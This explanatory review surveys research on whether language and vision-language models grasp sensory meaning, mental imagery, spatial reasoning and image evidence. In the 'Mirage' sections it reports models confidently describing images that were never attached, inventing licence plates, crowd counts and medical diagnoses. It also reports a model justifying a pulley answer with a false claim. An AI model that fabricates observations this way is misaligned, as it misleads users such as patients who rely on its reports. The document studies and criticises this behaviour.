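Xu and colleagues also asked whether learning from images helps. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. Only GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images. For each of the 18 scales, the researchers measured how strongly people's ratings correlated with their ratings for vision. The correlation was .69 for ease of picturing a word and .01 for taste. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most correlated with vision. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

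However, GPT-4 was also newer and much larger than GPT-3.5, and a bigger text-only model might have made the same gains. Any better model had the most room to improve on the scales where GPT-3.5 was especially bad. One of these was touch, which is correlated with vision in people's ratings. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's touch ratings correlated with human ratings at −.10. Xu and colleagues call their analysis a pilot and acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images.

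Other comparisons suggest that a model's size matters more than training on images. In Marjieh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 beat the average of the older models by .15 for colour, but it also did so by .16 for pitch, .16 for taste and .14 for consonants, none of which a photograph shows. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which they took to be similar in size but with more training on media other than text. GPT-4o scored .44 on vision to GPT-4's .69, and .69 on hearing to GPT-4's .71, so the extra training brought no visible benefit for either sense.

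Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained without images, performed comparably to GPT-4. They take this to support their claim that models struggle with the senses, but it also weakens their claim about images. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 all matched human word ratings more closely than GPT-3.5 did. Larger models tended to match them more closely, although size explained only 16% of the variance.

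In October, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) published a cleaner test in *A failure of Imagination*. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums as separate lines, shuffled the lines, and asked models how many of each shape the program would draw. Anyone who sees the drawing can count the shapes at a glance, but a solver with only the coordinates must work out which lines join and at what angles.

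One study compared Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo with the image-trained versions of the same models. Given a drawing, the image-trained versions did well. Given only the program that produces the drawing, they did no better than the text-only originals and far worse than with the drawing. Probes, which are small programs trained here to read the number of shapes from the models' internal vectors, did better than chance but equally well with either version. Image training had therefore added no visual structure to the way the models processed text.

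Singh and colleagues then trained an image-trained model to produce the vectors it would have had on seeing the drawing, given only the program. Its score on the text version rose, even for drawings more complex than those in training. So what a model learns from images can help it with text, but ordinary image training doesn't seem to make this happen. The result covers a geometry puzzle and two fairly small families of models, and it might not hold for word ratings. Research on reading is also divided. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) notes that image-trained models can match brain activity better for single words, while text-only models can do better when the comparison concerns meaning drawn from experience.

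### Ratings the models may have read

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms are on the internet, so models may have been trained on the ratings. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for psychologists, warns that a model that has seen ratings for "table" and "freedom" may reproduce them and still be bad at rating new words. It recommends searching the training data of fully open models, which can't be done with GPT-4. Memorization might also explain some of why larger models do better. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models have learned published personality and values questionnaires, and that larger models within a family have generally learned them better.

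A model is unlikely to have memorised all of the roughly 440,000 averages in the Lancaster norms (40,000 words on 11 scales), but it may have memorised some. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) avoids this problem by using invented words, which nobody had rated. It describes a program that predicts sensory ratings from a word's vector, and compares the program's predictions for these words with people's choices of which ones evoke a given sense. The predictions and choices correlated at .73 for interoception, .69 for hearing and .56 for vision, so the program must have picked up something about how a word's spelling or sound suggests a sensation. The correlation was not significant for smell, touch or three of the five body parts.

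Newly collected ratings are another safeguard. For *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026), 291 native Mandarin speakers rated 3,000 words on the same 11 scales. Simple statistical models predicted these ratings from text-based representations of the words, with an average correlation of .62. Predictions were better for vision and hearing than for taste and smell.

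Models score poorly on smell partly because most words have little to do with it. The average smell rating in the Chinese data was 0.59 out of 5, and smell was the strongest sense for only 19 of the 3,000 words. When nearly every word is rated close to zero, small disagreements among raters make up much of the variation, so any predictor will correlate poorly with the ratings. Tests with actual odours address the separate question of whether models know how smells relate to one another.

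### Rating a dimension and bringing it up

A rating question specifies which dimension the model should consider, but someone explaining a strange noise or an uneasy feeling isn't given one. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared the two situations in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those three are the most recent models in any of these studies, though newer ones have since been released.

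In the rating test, the models scored 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and movement, by rating their agreement with sentences like "I relate this word to emotion". Larger models did better, and the best model's average correlation with people's ratings was .76, against an estimated human limit of .87.

The other test used abstract nouns and did not specify any dimensions. In an earlier study, people had listed whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind for words like "justice". A person might write "a courtroom", "anger at a bully" or "fairness". The models followed the same instructions for 293 nouns, giving four answers each time and repeating the task ten times. Another model sorted the answers into sensory or motor content, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. This let Chlapanis and colleagues check whether the words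 that prompt people to mention emotions also prompt a model to do so.

The models' responses mostly did not resemble people's. The best model's responses correlated with people's at .38, against an estimated limit of .97 for people, and GPT-5.4's at .30. Models gave far more verbal associations than people and far fewer inner states. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best model reached .37, while groups of people correlated with one another at .92. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

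Chlapanis and colleagues checked whether their methods had exaggerated the gap. Sorting the answers by hand for three models barely changed the correlations. On the 93 nouns in both tests, models reached 78% of the human limit when rating and 32% when listing. Changing the prompt or the number of answers did not close the gap. The original human study was in German, which could have added some mismatch in the first experiment.

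Chatbot training seems to be part of the cause, because versions of the models without it were moderately closer to people. A chatbot trained to give definition-like answers may have learned the emotional associations of "justice" but still list "fairness" and "law" out of habit. In two small Gemma models, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features whose activity followed people's ratings of emotion, movement and other dimensions. They also tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. Strengthening the feature for inner states raised the share of answers about inner states by 9.4 percentage points.

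Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found something similar for simple sensations. They gave four small open models short phrases such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A", took the vector at the end of each phrase from every layer, and mapped the distances between these vectors. Colours formed a circle in the middle layers that broke up towards the output. Pitches formed an arc and tastes a rough version of the human map, and both also degraded in later layers. The layout of emotions degraded less. So a model can hold a human-like arrangement partway through its computation and largely lose it by the time it produces a word. Singh and Chopra warn that the match is evidence of similar organisation, not of human-like perception.

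The form of a question can matter as much as the knowledge a model has learned. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's similarity structure for English words correlated with people's at .19. After further training on human ratings of about 2,400 words, the correlation was .72 on an evaluation set of 1,572 words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to .58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on the body parts, from .11 to .35.

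A few thousand ratings can't teach a model how a thousand other things feel, so it must have learned most of what it needed in its original training and learned how to use the scale from the ratings. When Wu and colleagues trained it on sensory questions and answers instead, its ratings improved only slightly. The skill depended on the task, so it is hard to predict from a model's rating score what it will do when it has to explain something.

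### Choosing an unusual tool

Tool problems come closer to that kind of use. Psychologists call the actions that an object makes possible its affordances, and many have thought that people learn these by handling things. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) uses 20 problems in which the usual tool is missing. For example, someone has to hammer a nail without a hammer and can choose a saucepan, a screwdriver, a saw or something irrelevant. The saucepan works because it is heavy, hard and flat, but a model that followed word associations would pick the screwdriver or the saw, which appear near "hammer" in many texts.

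In their first experiment, 100 people chose the right object about 86% of the time. GPT-4o scored 85% when told to evaluate each object before choosing, but about 12 points below people when it had to answer at once. GPT-3.5 scored 47 points below people overall. It rejected a swimming cap for carrying water because the cap "is designed to keep water out", while GPT-4o suggested turning the cap upside down and using it as a pouch. For sweeping a floor, GPT-4o always chose a wig, explaining in one answer that its strands could act like broom bristles, while GPT-3.5 never chose it.

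A second experiment, with 296 people, repeated the result and added harder versions.

| Condition | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects in words | 88.2% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 75.3% |
| Nine objects in words | 79.1% | 71.0% | not tested | 65.3% |
| Four objects in pictures | 85.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 47.3% |

GPT-4o did about as well with pictures as with words, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 points lower with pictures. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better, although the problems are now public. Gjerde and colleagues built on a study by Eunice Yiu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved 76% of similar problems, compared with 85% for children and 96% for adults. Step-by-step reasoning, which Yiu and colleagues did not allow, accounted for most of GPT-4o's improvement in the newer study.

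These results are better evidence of usable knowledge than ratings are. To choose the saucepan, a model has to identify which properties matter for hitting a nail and find them in an object people associate with cooking. The test supplies the candidates, though, so it measures judging hypotheses more than forming them. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o reached its answers as people did. In the first experiment, 65% of participants said afterwards that they had solved the problems by visualising them, and 23% said they had reasoned about the objects' properties, which is closer to what GPT-4o wrote.

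Both GPT models failed a problem that involved choosing a substitute for a knife to cut a cucumber into cubes. Most people (80%) chose the ruler, but the models mostly chose the vegetable peeler, and their answers described the ruler as not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that the problem depends on a fine judgment, that a ruler is too blunt to cut most things but thin and hard enough to cut something as soft as a cucumber, and that this may be difficult to learn without handling the objects. A single question can't establish that, but people seldom have a reason to write down this kind of detail.

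## Whether imagery problems can be solved without pictures

In the tool study, most people said they had used mental pictures to find an answer and GPT-4o listed properties, but both usually chose the right object. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much these two methods differ. The argument is now relevant to language models because some of them do well on problems thought to require a mental picture.

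### The argument over mental images

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects built from cubes and asked whether both drawings showed the same object. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees that one drawing was turned from the other. This suggested that they were turning an image of the object in their minds at a steady speed.

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn built a theory on results like this. He held that mental images have a pictorial format, and that people inspect them much as they would inspect an object in front of them. In 1973 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the underlying representation is a description, whatever the experience is like. He later explained the rotation times by arguing that people know turning a real object further takes longer, and reproduce that timing when asked to imagine turning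 it.

Response times alone can't show whether mental images are pictorial. Suppose a program stores an object as a list of coordinates and turns it five degrees at a time. It needs 12 rounds of arithmetic for 60 degrees and 24 for 120, so its times also rise in a straight line with the angle, though it has no picture. Brain research later strengthened the case for pictorial images, and in 2015 Kosslyn and Joel Pearson published an article subtitled "Ending the imagery debate".

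Research on people without mental images has reopened the question of whether imagery problems require a mental picture. Between 1% and 4% of people report that they never see anything in the mind's eye, a condition called aphantasia. McCarty and Morales report that these people do almost as well as everyone else on imagery problems, which suggests that a picture isn't necessary. Many say they solve the problems with words. In a 2024 study by Kay, Keogh and Pearson, people with aphantasia were slower at mental rotation than other people, but more accurate.

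This doesn't prove Pylyshyn right, because people with aphantasia may have pictorial images without being aware of them. Imagery may also consist of two abilities. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) distinguishes object imagery, which covers colour, texture and shape, from spatial imagery, which covers position, direction and movement. In a 2021 drawing study by Bainbridge and colleagues, people with aphantasia remembered objects less well than others did, but their memory for locations was normal. Somebody with only spatial imagery might be able to mentally turn a letter on its side without picturing it.

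### From a D and a J to an umbrella

In 1989 Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah tested whether people could discover something new in a mental image. In one item, people had to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom centre.

The answer is an umbrella. Nothing in the instructions mentions one, and the shape is hard to guess before the last step, so psychologists took a correct answer as a sign that the person had looked at an image and recognised it.

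The item can also be solved with coordinates. On graph paper, the D's straight side can run from (0, 0) up to (0, 2), with its curve bulging out to (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x). The straight side now runs horizontally from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), and the curve peaks above its middle at (−1, 1), which makes a dome on a flat base. The J hangs from the middle of the base and ends in a hook. Someone who had only read that an umbrella is a dome with a stick under the middle and a curved handle could name the result.

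The umbrella problem can be solved without a picture if the solver knows the shapes of letters and objects as descriptions. People almost certainly don't solve it by this arithmetic, but a text-only model could, or it could reason more loosely in words ("flat side down, so it looks like a dome").

### What McCarty and Morales found

McCarty and Morales reworded 12 items from the 1989 study and wrote 48 new ones with two to four steps each. In one, the solver puts two capital Bs side by side, mirrors the left one, slides them together until their vertical lines overlap, and adds a small v on top to make a butterfly. In one of the hardest, the solver makes a computer mouse out of an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D.

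The researchers recruited 100 American adults online and gave each person 15 of the 60 items, chosen at random. Participants heard recorded instructions, with code words for the letters ("B, as in Bravo"), so that seeing printed letters could not help them. They could replay the recordings but could not draw. The models received the instructions as typed text.

Many items have several defensible answers. One drawing might show balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. McCarty and Morales therefore had 376 other people look at a drawing of each final shape and rate how well it represented a given answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). They also rated every answer themselves and averaged their score with the outside score to get the final grade. The table shows the mean grades, with the models set to reason at length, and the p-value for the difference from people.

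| Solver | Mean grade | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | below .0001 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | .0004 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | below .0001 |
| o3 | 3.13 | .0067 |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o4-mini | 2.66 | .441 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | .590 |

All the other models did worse than people. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 2.12.

GPT-5 scored higher the more reasoning it wrote before answering, from 2.04 at the minimal setting to 2.53 at low, 2.97 at medium and 3.35 at the highest. o3's mean score fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it had to generate an image at each step. Two weaker models did about equally well with and without pictures.

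The participants also filled in a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images are, with scores from 16 to 80. One person scored 16, the minimum, which indicates aphantasia, and came fifth out of 100 on the task. Of the seven people with the most vivid images, four ranked 77th or lower. Vividness was not significantly correlated with grades (r = −.17). The ranks are rough, since everybody answered a different set of 15 items and some items were much harder than others. But if the task measures pictorial imagery, it is odd that people who reported more vivid images did no better.

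### Whether the best models worked from words alone

McCarty and Morales conclude that language alone may be enough for the task. They softened the subtitle from "evidence for propositional reasoning-based mental imagery" in the 2025 version to "emergent mental imagery" in the revised version. The weaker claim, that some models do at least as well as typical online participants, seems right. Models are unlikely to have memorised answers to 48 items that did not exist before the study, and none solved all 12 published items.

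The claim about language is much less secure, because every model that beat people had been trained on images. The models known to be text-only did badly. Qwen 3 had the lowest mean of all, at 1.58, and DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also scored lower than people. Qwen 3 VL, the version with image training, scored 1.99, but the difference from Qwen 3 was not significant (p = .109), so it is not good evidence that images helped. A test with only 60 items could easily miss a real difference of that size, though. The open models were also weaker in general than the leading commercial ones, so their failure doesn't show that a stronger text-only model would fail too.

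o3's lead over people is also doubtful. McCarty and Morales made 18 comparisons with people, and with that many, some would probably look significant by luck. They therefore lowered the usual threshold of .05 to .05/18, or .0028. At .0067, o3 misses it, although they list it among the models that beat people. The other three pass.

The models could also take notes, which gave them an advantage. A model can write down that the dome now faces upward and refer back to this two steps later, whereas the participants had to keep everything in their heads. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is probably the closest match to the participants' situation, and it scored 2.04 to their 2.85. A fairer test would let people take notes in words, but not draw, and measure how far their grades rise.

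McCarty and Morales, who knew the intended answers, added their own ratings because the outside raters gave high marks to answers that were too literal, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. They gave the top rating more often than the outside raters did. Each distinct answer was graded once, so the same answer got the same rating whether it came from a model or a person. But this method could still favour a solver whose guesses tend to match the intended answers. Both sets of ratings are published, so anyone can check whether the ranking holds with the outside raters alone.

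### Three explanations and what would separate them

McCarty and Morales consider three ways a model might solve these items. It might reason entirely in propositional form, using facts about shapes that it learned from text. It might reason in propositional form but also use facts about how things look that it learned from images in training. Or it might form something pictorial and recognise the result, as people are thought to do.

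One reason given for doubting the pictorial explanation is that image generators make mistakes when they have to combine several elements. But those mistakes are poor evidence about the internal vectors of a language model answering in text.

To test whether text is enough, researchers would need to give the new items to a strong text-only model and to an otherwise identical model also trained on images. If the text-only model did as well as both the image-trained model and people, the first explanation would be sufficient. If the image-trained model did clearly better, images must have contributed something, but either of the other explanations could still be right. The two Qwen models come closest to such a pair, but both are too weak to be informative. In the October study of drawing code, image training did not help small models with text, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

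Choosing between the second and third explanations requires looking at the model's internal activity. If the representation of the D is pictorial, a probe should be able to read the position of each stroke, and those positions should move together when the model is told to turn the letter. Researchers could then use steering to shift the J from the middle of the base to its edge. If the answer changed from "umbrella" to something that suited the new shape, the model would be using the layout. If the answer stayed the same, the layout might exist without affecting it. A model that works from descriptions should also lose more accuracy than people do on items whose shapes have no short name. No one has run these tests on the imagery items.

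### Later tests in words

Some later tests also pose spatial problems entirely in text and include models without image training. One uses paper folding. Suppose a square sheet has columns numbered 1 to 4 from the left and rows numbered 1 to 4 from the top. Someone folds the right half over the left, folds the bottom half up over the top, and punches a hole at column 1, row 2. Arithmetic can also replace the picture here, because unfolding the sheet copies a hole in column c to column 5 − c and a hole in row r to row 5 − r. The sheet therefore has four holes, at (1, 2), (4, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 3).

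*MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave models problems like this as grids of characters and asked for the location, size and shape of every hole. The best score was 25%, from o3, which had at least matched people on the letter items. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, did no better on the same test. Misreading the format can't explain all of o3's errors, because it scored 71.6% on a task that only required it to transfer spatial information.

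The folding problems are harder in some ways. More than half of the problem types also involve turning the sheet between folds, and one misplaced hole makes the whole answer wrong. By contrast, an umbrella is still recognisable if its handle is slightly off centre. This tolerance for rough answers may explain much of the difference, since text-trained models learn coarse layouts better than fine ones.

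Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described rooms in simulated houses to language models and asked, among other things, how the rooms would look from a different viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a successor to the text-only DeepSeek-V3, answered 10.2% of the viewpoint questions correctly when it had to reply immediately and 42.7% when it could reason step by step. But step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by about 4 points and a small Qwen model's by nearly 16.

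Pan and colleagues also gave the questions to at least three native speakers of each of eight languages, who were not allowed to take notes. Everyone scored 0% on the viewpoint questions. Skipped questions counted as wrong, and a score of exactly zero in every language suggests that people mostly gave up. Pan and colleagues attribute the scores to the limits of memory and plan to repeat the test with notes. The pilot was tiny, but it supports the worry about the letter items that a test measures memory as well as imagery when only the model can write things down.

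Jiang, Qin and Li (2026), in *SpatialText*, also found that models had trouble with viewpoint. The models handled compass directions well but often failed to work out left and right from a position inside a room. Some assumed common arrangements, such as a bed on the north side, regardless of the description.

### Pulleys

Psychologists have used pulley systems to study imagery because people seem to imagine the rope moving through the system one part at a time. The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force a person needs to lift a load. With an advantage of 2, a person can lift a 100-newton load by pulling with 50 newtons, but has to pull the rope twice as far as the load rises.

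Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four models from 2023 and 2024 the computer code for drawings of pulley systems, without the drawings. The models had to estimate the mechanical advantage, which was always a whole number from 1 to 5. They were right 23% to 26% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys, a reasonable rule of thumb, and they ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope.

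In a second experiment, each working system appeared beside a jumble of the same parts in random positions. The models picked the working system 80.7% of the time. In a third, the other system looked properly connected but passed no force to the load, and accuracy fell to 50.8%, about chance.

The models' explanations were unreliable even when their choices were right. GPT-4 justified one correct choice by claiming that the system it chose had more pulleys, when both systems had three. Robertson and Wolff did not test people on these drawings, and newer models would probably do better. The third experiment is still a good design to reuse, because a model can't solve it by counting parts.

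### When the problem arrives as a picture

The problems so far were given as words or code. *Hyperphantasia*, by Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), instead contains 1,200 image puzzles in which the solver must fill in what is missing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the hardest level.

| Puzzle | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a number after joining listed dots | 100 (assumed) | 96 | 0 |
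| Name an object from dots on its outline | 95.2 | 68 | 25 |
| Extend a broken edge of a triangle to the right point | 89.3 | 43 | 25 |
| Predict where a thrown ball lands | 52.3 | 24 | 25 |

On average, people scored 84.2% and Gemini 57.8%. Sepehri and colleagues did not formally test people on the number puzzles, which they found trivially easy. Without those puzzles, the averages are 79% and 45%, so the gap widens from about 26 to 34 percentage points.

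Gemini kept up only on the number puzzle, which is also the only one where the question lists the crucial information in words, as pairs of dots to join. Sepehri and colleagues point out that a model can learn which pairs make which digit without forming an image. In the other three, the solver has to get the evidence from the picture.

Some of the failures have little to do with imagination. When the researchers drew the lines between the dots, making the digits visible, GPT-4o's score rose from 3% to 76%, but four other models still scored 0% because they could not read even the finished picture.

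Sepehri and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which helped within limits. After practice on easy triangle puzzles, the model solved 95% of the easy ones but only 9% of the medium ones, because it had learned to pick whichever point was closest to the visible part of the edge. Practice on a mixture of easy and medium ball puzzles worked better, raising its score on the hard ones from 18% to 44%, compared with 52% for people. It's unclear from the scores whether the model learned to simulate the ball's path or found a better rule of thumb.

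Hayashi and Hirata tested GPT-5.2 on problems like Shepard and Metzler's. Each question shows a stack of cubes and three alternatives, and the task is to find the alternative that is not a rotated copy. GPT-5.2 scored 50%, compared with about 79% for people in an earlier study and 33% for guessing. Hayashi and Hirata then connected GPT-5.2 to a program that rotated the stacks on request and sent back the new view, so the model no longer had to imagine the rotation. It still scored only between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs.

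In a variation on the experiment, the program could also reset every stack to the same standard angle, and the score rose to between 85% and 97.5%. GPT-5.2 could therefore compare two stacks seen from the same side, but it had trouble working out how one view related to another. Shown a stack before and after a 15-degree turn, it named the correct direction in only one of six cases. VGGT, a vision model trained to recover camera positions, aligned 41 of 80 pairs of views in one attempt, whereas the language model with the rotation program aligned 14 of 80 with up to 12 attempts. VGGT has the same general architecture as language models, so the difference probably comes from training.

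*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that some other vision models also hold enough information in their middle layers to solve several kinds of mental rotation problem. One of them is DINOv3, which learned from images without text supervision. A model trained to fill in hidden parts of images failed at every layer, so a multimodal model that relies on that kind of encoder may never receive the information it needs. Long written reasoning can partly make up for this. *WM-VLM* (2026) reports that models that take images sometimes answer rotation questions correctly, but usually after writing a great deal.

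The Rush Hour puzzles allow the most direct comparison, because Zeller and colleagues posed them both as pictures and as text. Gemini 3 matched people only when it had the text, which people would find very hard to use because they would have to calculate which vehicles might collide. From pictures, it did about as well as people would with five to ten seconds per puzzle.

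## Whether models that receive images use them as evidence

People and models can often answer a question about a picture without seeing it, whereas solving a Rush Hour puzzle requires knowing where the vehicles are. Suppose a researcher shows a model a photograph of a yellow banana and asks what colour the banana is. A model that ignored the photograph would probably still answer "yellow", because most of the bananas people write about are yellow. A photograph of a green banana would be a better test.

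Most tests of image understanding report the percentage of correct answers, but a model can get some answers right without using the images. The wording of a question can hint at the answer, and the wrong options may be implausible. In medical tests, a model that always names the most common disease will often be right. The questions may also be in the training data, since most tests are on the internet. In an image-free test, researchers ask a model the same questions without the images and measure how far its score falls.

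### Descriptions of missing images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions that each refer to a picture, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, with no picture attached. An answer counted as a mirage if the model described the picture without expressing doubt or pointing out that it was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models did this more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and said there were 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

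Many evaluations tell the model to base its answer on the visual evidence. When given that instruction but no image, most of the models described one anyway 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again without attaching one. The model diagnosed diseases more often than it reported normal results, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. A patient whose upload failed could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

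The prompts in the diagnosis test stated that one image was attached, which encourages the mistake. The tests also used the interfaces meant for programmers. In the ordinary chat apps, models pointed out the missing image more often, unless the user typed "Number of attachments: 1". The behaviour therefore depends a good deal on the setting, but it shows that a detailed description of a picture is not evidence that the model used one.

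### Scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six established benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological, and three are general. For each model and benchmark they calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

A model that gets 80% with the images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 60/80, or 0.75. The four models averaged between 0.7 and 0.8. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

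The formula takes no account of lucky guesses. If each question has four options, a model that picks at random gets 25%, so only 35 of the 60 points come from hints or knowledge, and only 55 of the 80 points are better than luck. The corrected score is

(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 0.64.

The correction matters more for weaker models. A model that scores 40% with the images and 25% by guessing without them has a mirage score of 0.63. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images could reach a mirage score of 0.71 by guessing without them.

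The correction also noticeably changes real results. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option questions on academic subjects, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% with images and about 45% without, which gives a mirage score of 0.55, or 0.35 after the correction. In Asadi and colleagues' own results, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the questions on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. This is an exception to their claim that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every case.

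Chance also affects audits of individual questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines MMStar, whose creators had removed questions that models could answer without the image. On 20.2% of the remaining questions, a group of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. But answers unrelated to the questions would produce such ties 17.0% of the time, so chance explains most of them.

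Even after these corrections, hints in the text raise scores on several well-known benchmarks. To find out whether a model can use a picture, researchers need its scores with and without images, and the score from guessing.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from the text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They left out the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of the explanations it wrote read just like ones written by people.

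The model could not have learned to read X-rays this way, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and their correct options were written. The radiologists and the commercial models had not practised these patterns. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA does not demonstrate skill with X-rays, but it doesn't show that the commercial models ignored the X-rays when they were given them.

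Test designers often look for questions of this kind by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 this way and also by leaving the image out without comment. It scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. The instruction lowered its score in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and raised it in five.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works more cautiously when told to guess, and otherwise picks up hidden patterns in the questions. That is possible, but they tested only GPT-5.1 and did not examine its internal activity. The instruction may just have made the model more hesitant. Either way, a designer who relies on the instruction will miss some questions that don't need the image.

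### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy for existing benchmarks, called B-Clean. Researchers run every model they want to compare on the benchmark without its images, don't mention that the images are missing, and discard each question that at least one model answers correctly. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's practice questions and discard whatever that model gets right. Then they run all the models, with images, on the remaining questions.

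Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and skipped the optional training step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with images, before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
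| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean discarded about three quarters of each benchmark, but that share overstates how many questions were flawed, because the method also discards good questions that a model happened to guess correctly. If three models guess independently on a question with four options, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.75³, or 42%. B-Clean would therefore discard about 58% of the questions in a sound benchmark of four-option questions. The more models researchers compare, the more questions they lose.

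All three models got every remaining MMMU-Pro question wrong without the image, but got 67% to 73% right with it. Guessing again would have gotten only about a quarter right, so this is good reason to think the models use images as evidence on academic questions.

On MicroVQA, the same models got 15% to 23% of the questions right, about what guessing among five options would give. These scores are almost no evidence that the models got any information from the microscope images. Some questions may have wrong answer keys, and cleaning would tend to keep those questions because models rarely agree with a wrong key.

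Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures, because the scores depend on which models took part. They also note that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the benchmarks. The swaps are weak evidence, because the two models were within two points of each other after cleaning, and on one benchmark they were only 0.4 points apart before it.

### Answerable without the image, but not ignored

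A model may be able to answer a question from the text alone and still use the image when it has one. Similarly, a doctor who reads that a heavy smoker has a persistent cough can guess the diagnosis and still study the X-ray carefully. Asadi and colleagues accept this, and say they do not claim that models never use images.

*JMed48k* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without images on 2,579 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. It sorts the answers into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. Total scores don't show the sizes of these groups. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with images and 60 without. The images may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 40 and spoiled 20. In the second case, they changed whether 60 answers were right, although the score rose by only 20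 points.

When an image leads a model to a wrong answer, that is evidence that the model used the image, though badly. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports results on optical illusions and other odd pictures. In one of its six categories, GPT-4 Turbo got 88% right without the pictures. With the pictures, GPT-5 mini got 25% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 47%. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but the pictures probably caused the wrong answers, since the text pointed to the right ones.

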